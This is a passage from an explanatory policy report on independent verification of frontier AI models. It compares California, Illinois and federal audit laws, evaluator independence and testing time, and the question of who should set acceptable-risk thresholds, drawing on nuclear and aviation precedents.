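SB 813 requires more of verifiers. Applicants must demonstrate their expertise and submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could bring what developers have learned from testing into the criteria. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

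Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Earlier versions of SB 813 gave them a strong reason to do so, because certification would have helped them if they were sued over harm caused by a model.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification is a defence against liability |
| Later amendment | The court presumes the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff shows otherwise |
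| Enacted law | The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

The enacted version is better for victims because a careless verifier can't block their claim. It also gives developers less reason to pay for verification, and those that do will probably expect a good result.

The legislature also dropped a plan, described in a California State Assembly analysis, for a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted law only requires the agency to identify and consider standards that others have written. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, as the source of the bill.

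### The FRONTIER Act: judging the plan itself

The federal bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also need an IVO to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. In the example above, an IVO could criticise the second company for giving testers only three days, even though the company had kept its promise.

The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove a finding before the government saw it. It would also assess models the developer uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

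A model's safeguards would be acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the worst accident would cost $2 trillion. If the chance of that accident is 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is $40 billion and it fails. An IVO can't determine from a hacking test score which estimate is right, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

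Supporters see this freedom as an advantage. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

Catastrophes are too rare for outcomes alone to drive lax IVOs out of such a market. If an IVO wrongly approves models that together carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of a clean record after ten years. During that time, developers looking for an easy assessment could keep hiring it.

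The bill would partly address this by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified lacked acceptable safeguards or if its methods became obsolete, even if no disaster had occurred. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That would reward candid reports, but officials would need enough expertise to tell a good assessment from a lenient one. The bill provides for expert panels to advise them.

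### Something to audit against

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which can guide how an auditor collects evidence and documents conclusions but don't set a limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack. Of the finished standards described so far, ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the easiest to audit against, but it applies to companies, not models.

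OpenAI and other founders set up the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, in 2026 to make standards easier to check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into practical assessment criteria.

Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a company meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 on accountability for AI risk. A specification might require the company to name the responsible executive and provide a signed approval dated before each model's release, and require the assessor to examine ten releases. If two approvals were missing, both assessors would find the same fault, but they could still disagree about whether the executive had approved a model that was too dangerous.

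The specifications are also meant to be modular. A hospital might buy a scheduling assistant from a firm that uses another company's model on a third company's servers. If assessors had already checked the model and the servers against Appia's criteria, the hospital's assessor could reuse that evidence and concentrate on the assistant. This would save work, but a mistake in the model's assessment could affect the assessment of every product that uses the model. The assistant might also give the model tools that the model's assessor never tested.

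A separate OpenAI playbook asks evaluators to disclose much the same details as the International Network's guide does. With those details, the hospital's assessor could tell whether the earlier test applies.

In its announcement, OpenAI presents the specifications as future work. It doesn't explain who funds Appia or how the foundation will approve its texts, although OpenAI could be assessed under criteria it helps to write. It also doesn't promise any acceptance thresholds.

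### Voluntary access and the White House accord

Some developers are giving evaluators more access than the state laws require. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* calls this the field's first embedded partnership of its kind and reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was interested in a similar arrangement. By mid-November, as described above, Anthropic had also chosen METR, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators.

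An embedded evaluator can see how a test was set up, ask why somebody changed it and follow an incident as it develops. An outside tester who gets a nearly finished model for a few days can do little of this. But companies offer embedded access voluntarily, and no American law would stop them from withdrawing it after a damaging report.

On 29 September the heads of five AI developers and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. According to the newsletter AI Central, the document is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines or penalties.

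AI Central also objects to a line suggesting that the measures could later become law. It thinks the signatories would then have written rules that they already meet but smaller competitors would struggle to afford. The cost to small companies would depend on whom such a law covered. The Illinois law, for example, exempts developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less from its audit requirement.

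The signatories have since accepted two deadlines, which appear below with the dates in the state laws.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord signatories hire an external auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord signatories have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin; California's criteria for IVOs are due |
| 1 January 2029 | California's register of auditors opens |

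No state scheme was therefore operating in December 2026. If the accord's signatories keep to schedule, they will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could spend January studying each company, but if they gave a verdict that month, they would have to use criteria they had chosen themselves or agreed with the company.

### Who pays the verifier

The Illinois audit, SB 813 and the federal compliance audit all let the developer pay the auditor, but forbid payments that depend on the result. An auditor therefore can't receive a bonus for a clean report, though it may still worry that it will lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

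Accenture has a second business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the company's tools to other businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. The embedded partnership is voluntary, but the wording of the laws would matter a great deal if a similar firm applied to do a legally required check:

- Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. A firm that sells services alongside a developer could argue that it has no such interest.
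- AB 1405 also bars business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, which is harder to get around.
- The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to show its independence from the AI industry. A firm that earns money from promoting AI tools would probably have the most trouble with this test.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

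OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A ban on payments tied to results might not cover such help. METR disclosed the conflict, so readers can take it into account, but METR still needs resources that OpenAI controls.

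The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs report their sources of funding. A stronger remedy would have a regulator collect a fee from developers and assign the verifiers itself. Developers would still pay for verification but could no longer reward a lenient firm with more work. None of the three state laws sets up such a system.

### Too little time and too few evaluators

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five days but got four. It disclosed this and reduced the scope of its assessment.

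Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even if those were all working days, they would fall short of the 20 given in both AEF-1 and the EU's code.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Illinois law meets only part of this demand, because it requires a compliance audit but sets no minimum period for testing a model.

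Spending more time on each model would put more pressure on a small field. Freedman estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and few of them can test for every danger. A biology team that spent 20 business days on each model could test about 12 a year, which would not be enough if six developers each released three models that year, for a total of 18.

AB 1405 may increase the supply of auditors by letting licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence. But accountants are better prepared to check whether a company followed its procedures than whether its model could help somebody make a virus. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. An accounting firm could then hire biologists, though it would have to compete with others for the few available.

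Strict independence rules would also worsen the shortage. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. AB 1405 takes a moderate approach. For 12 months after leaving a company, a former employee may not audit work there that they had a material part in.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company soon after. A longer ban might deter some specialists from auditing, but it would remove an obvious reason to be lenient with a possible employer.

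## Who should decide what is safe enough

Someone has to choose an acceptance threshold before a verifier can check a model against it. More and better test data would make that choice easier, but someone would still have to make it.

### What 900 clean runs leave open

Suppose a tester gives a model 300 dangerous requests and sees no failures. If the model failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

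If three testers each get 300 runs without a failure, they can pool them into 900, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.33 per cent. Pooling is valid only if the runs were independent and all three testers used the same system, test harness and scoring. A tester who left extra safeguards on, for example, would have tested a different system.

At the 0.33 per cent limit, a million similar uses could still produce about 3,300 failures, though the true number might be zero. Testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to lower the limit to ten per million. Even then, they would learn little about the risk from attackers, who don't choose their requests at random and will repeat whatever works.

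Whether 3,300 failures would be acceptable depends on the harm, the benefit and who gets each. Most people will put up with a free translation tool that garbles 3,300 sentences in a million, but hardly anyone will accept a chatbot that gives 3,300 would-be poisoners usable instructions. A patient who consults a medical chatbot gets the benefit along with the risk, while people who lose power after an AI-assisted attack on the grid may never have used the model.

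There are at least five answers to who should weigh these things. The table compares them on four points, and the ratings are judgements.

| Who decides | Knowledge of the systems | Independence from developers | Speed | Accountability to those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Highest | None | Days | Lawsuits and lost customers |
| A joint industry body | High | Low, unless outsiders have real votes | Weeks or months | Weak without a government supervisor |
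| A government agency | Depends on its staff and access | High on paper | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Elections and courts, in its own country |
| Licensed private regulators in competition | High, if developers must give access | Mixed, since developers pay them | Probably weeks or months | Through the government that licenses them |
| A committee open to all affected groups | Uneven | Mixed | Years | Widest, if the groups can afford to take part |

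### Each company for itself

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each developer should decide what is safe enough. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to make it safer, and Zuckerberg pointed out that the company had not asked its competitors to do so first.

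Zuckerberg expects trust to become a selling point, because nobody wants an agent that ignores its instructions, and he thinks liability gives companies another reason to be careful. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports that he also wants more, and more varied, independent evaluators. His position therefore allows for outside testing but leaves the final decision to the company.

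Market pressure works best when the customer is also the victim. A developer whose agent deletes its users' files will lose those users. But a jailbreak that helps a criminal attack a hospital does not harm the paying customer, so the market gives the developer little reason to fix it. Liability helps, but only up to what the company can pay. If a company worth $200 billion caused $500 billion of damage, at least $300 billion would probably go uncompensated, unless insurance covered it.

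The Muse delay is evidence that a company can slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that companies choose good thresholds, since neither press account mentions what Meta found or which result ended the delay.

### How far the companies' limits differ

The leading developers disagree on how large a disaster their safety policies should be designed to prevent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares their definitions of such a disaster. The last two columns of the table apply these definitions to two invented events, both caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

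| Developer | Harm the policy is meant to prevent | 80 deaths, little damage | No deaths, $5 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Covered | Covered |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not covered | Covered |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not covered | Not covered |
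| Google DeepMind | "Severe" and "significant" harm, with no figures | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's figures come from the framework it wrote to comply with the law, and they are close to the definition of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its older voluntary policy uses the same term for much more extreme events, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's definition dates from April 2025, before any of these laws passed. Some of the difference between the companies' definitions may reflect when and why each wrote its document. This also suggests that legislation can make such definitions more similar.

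These figures define which harms matter, but a company also needs a test threshold for judging when a model has become capable of causing them. The Institute's reviewers found that such thresholds are rarely numerical. xAI sets numerical thresholds for some risks, but the reviewers considered them "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release. Meta has numerical test thresholds for some cyberattacks but none for chemical and biological risks.

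### How companies have loosened their own rules

Anthropic had one of the industry's firmest commitments. Its September 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each capability level with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable.

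On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. A board member wrote that the new approach avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

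The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds some outside scrutiny. It provides for regular risk reports, external review of those reports and recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. thezvi also credits the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. By 26 May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, so an outside reviewer could have started work under one version and finished under another.

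Other developers also loosened their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause, and Meta has also backslid. Google DeepMind (2025) did add a lower set of capability levels in an April 2026 update, to catch less extreme risks sooner. But that change makes the company pay attention earlier and does not replace the withdrawn promises about when it would stop.

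The Institute's seven reviewers gave no company more than a C+ overall. The grades call for some caution because the Institute campaigns on AI risk, one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the reviewers chose their own weights. The weakened promises are better evidence because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

Anthropic's reasoning may well be right. If so, it is a strong argument against Zuckerberg's position, because a company that would lose too much by stopping alone will end up with a safety threshold that depends on its least careful competitor.

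### A joint industry body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that can revise its tests as quickly as the models change, because "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here," as he wrote in July. He says the body would be "technically focused" while still supporting innovation. Axios found that he, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman broadly agree on outside testing before release and on a body that could restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

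Hassabis's proposal is specific about testing but does not make clear who decides what is safe enough. The body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", and tests would become compulsory once someone had shown that they work, but he does not say who would make either judgment. He would give board seats to independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but mentions none for consumers, workers or other people who might be harmed.

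The developers' conditional calls for a pause also leave open what would trigger one, what would end it and who would decide, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

A US-led body would also have trouble getting foreign developers to submit their models. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the only reason Hassabis gives for them to do so is access to the American market.

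### What the nuclear industry's own inspectors achieved

The best precedent for an industry body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, about nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

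In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees traces this cooperation to a shared fear that one more accident anywhere could end the industry. Safety improved. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically several times a year, and by the late 1990s the average was less than once a year. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after the accident.

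INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its management, and the top executives left the following year. INPO's peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant.

INPO and the NRC both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

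The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential, which encourages utilities to be candid but leaves people living near the plants uninformed. A public interest group sued for copies that INPO had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them secret.

AI developers may share the utilities' fear of a single disaster, but the utilities had two advantages. They mostly served separate regions, so a plant manager could admit a fault without losing customers to another utility. They also had a regulator that could close a plant, whereas the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no government supervisor.

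### Government, and what it delegates

Bill Gates told NBC in September that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough," according to Hindustan Times' *Why does Bill Gates want AI laws?*. But Zuckerberg had argued earlier that month that each lab could ensure the safety of its own models. Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, wants Congress to require AI systems to be monitored and to involve law enforcement in designing the safeguards, which he thinks would not slow the industry much. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised self-policing, Stan reported.

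A government can overrule a company that wants to release a dangerous model, and voters can replace the government. But an elected government may decide to accept more risk. President Trump has called the push for new AI laws a "hoax", and he and other opponents argue that strict rules would help China. Gates disagrees with him about the danger, but they also weigh the drawbacks of regulation differently, so a better test might not settle their dispute.

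Governments also know less about the systems than the companies do, so they tend to hand work back to the companies. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets employees of aircraft makers carry out part of its certification work. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people did this, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By November 2016, a few months before it certified the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

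The plane had a new system called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change or understand what it meant. Faulty sensor readings triggered the system on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

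Boeing's staff had knowledge the FAA lacked, but they worked for a company in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. A House committee later disclosed that in a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the respondents who did delegated work perceived potential undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the people who do this work and forbids companies from interfering with them.

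The FAA also made a decision about acceptable risk that it did not delegate. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, at a congressional hearing, so passengers in early 2019 could not have objected to the risk.

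An AI regulator modelled on the FAA, as Amodei has proposed, would probably face the same shortage of engineers. It could reduce the danger by delegating tests to outside evaluators instead of the developer's staff, and by publishing its risk estimates with its decisions.

### Licensed regulators in competition

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation does not make developers answer to the public. They propose instead that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

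Suppose the government allowed no more than ten serious failures per million uses. One regulator might demand very large tests before release, while another might accept smaller tests combined with constant monitoring and a duty to withdraw the model quickly. If the second method proved safer and cheaper, developers would switch to it, and the government would not need to choose between the two in advance.

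Competition can also favour the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to monitor the regulators and withdraw licences, but lax regulators, like lax verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, would be hard to spot when the failures are rare catastrophes.

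The plan also leaves the government to answer the central question of what is safe enough. The government would set the limit of ten failures per million, and private regulators would decide how to stay below it.

### A committee open to everyone affected

The case for a wider committee begins with the people at risk, most of whom are not customers, shareholders or American voters. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. South Africa wants independent international evaluation, Whitehead (2026) reports in *Gates Says Self-Regulation Isn't Enough on AI*. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro.

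Hassabis himself provides one of the better arguments for this view. He writes that questions such as which values people want to live by "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". He was writing about the economy and society after advanced AI, but deciding how many failures to tolerate for a given benefit is also a question of values.

Open committees are slow, as the late European standards show, and openness helps only groups that can pay someone to attend. Members who know little about the systems may also defer to the companies' experts. If every group can block a decision, the committee may protect some people from a new model while denying others a treatment the model could have helped discover. Those patients are also affected by the decision, but they are less likely to know it and send a representative.

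### Separating the limit from the test

The decision can be divided among several bodies. In 1986, after years of work and public comment, the NRC adopted a safety goal for reactors. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 Americans in 10,000 then died in accidents each year, so the goal was a risk of no more than about 5 in 10 million a year. Engineers worked out what this meant for reactor design, and INPO pushed the utilities to do better than the NRC's minimum requirements.

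In a similar arrangement for AI, a legislature or public agency would set the limit for each kind of harm after hearing from the people who would bear it. Technical experts, including the developers' own, would design tests of whether a model meets the limit, and verifiers the developer had not chosen would check the results. If the limit were ten serious failures per million uses, 900 test runs without a failure would be too few to show that a model met it. The developer could run more tests, restrict who can use the model or ask the agency for a different limit, but it could not decide that 900 runs were enough.

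The hard part would be estimating how often a failed test leads to real harm. Reactor engineers could use years of operating records to estimate how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have much less data, and their models change every few months. An early limit would therefore be partly a guess, and the agency would need reports of incidents and near misses to correct it.
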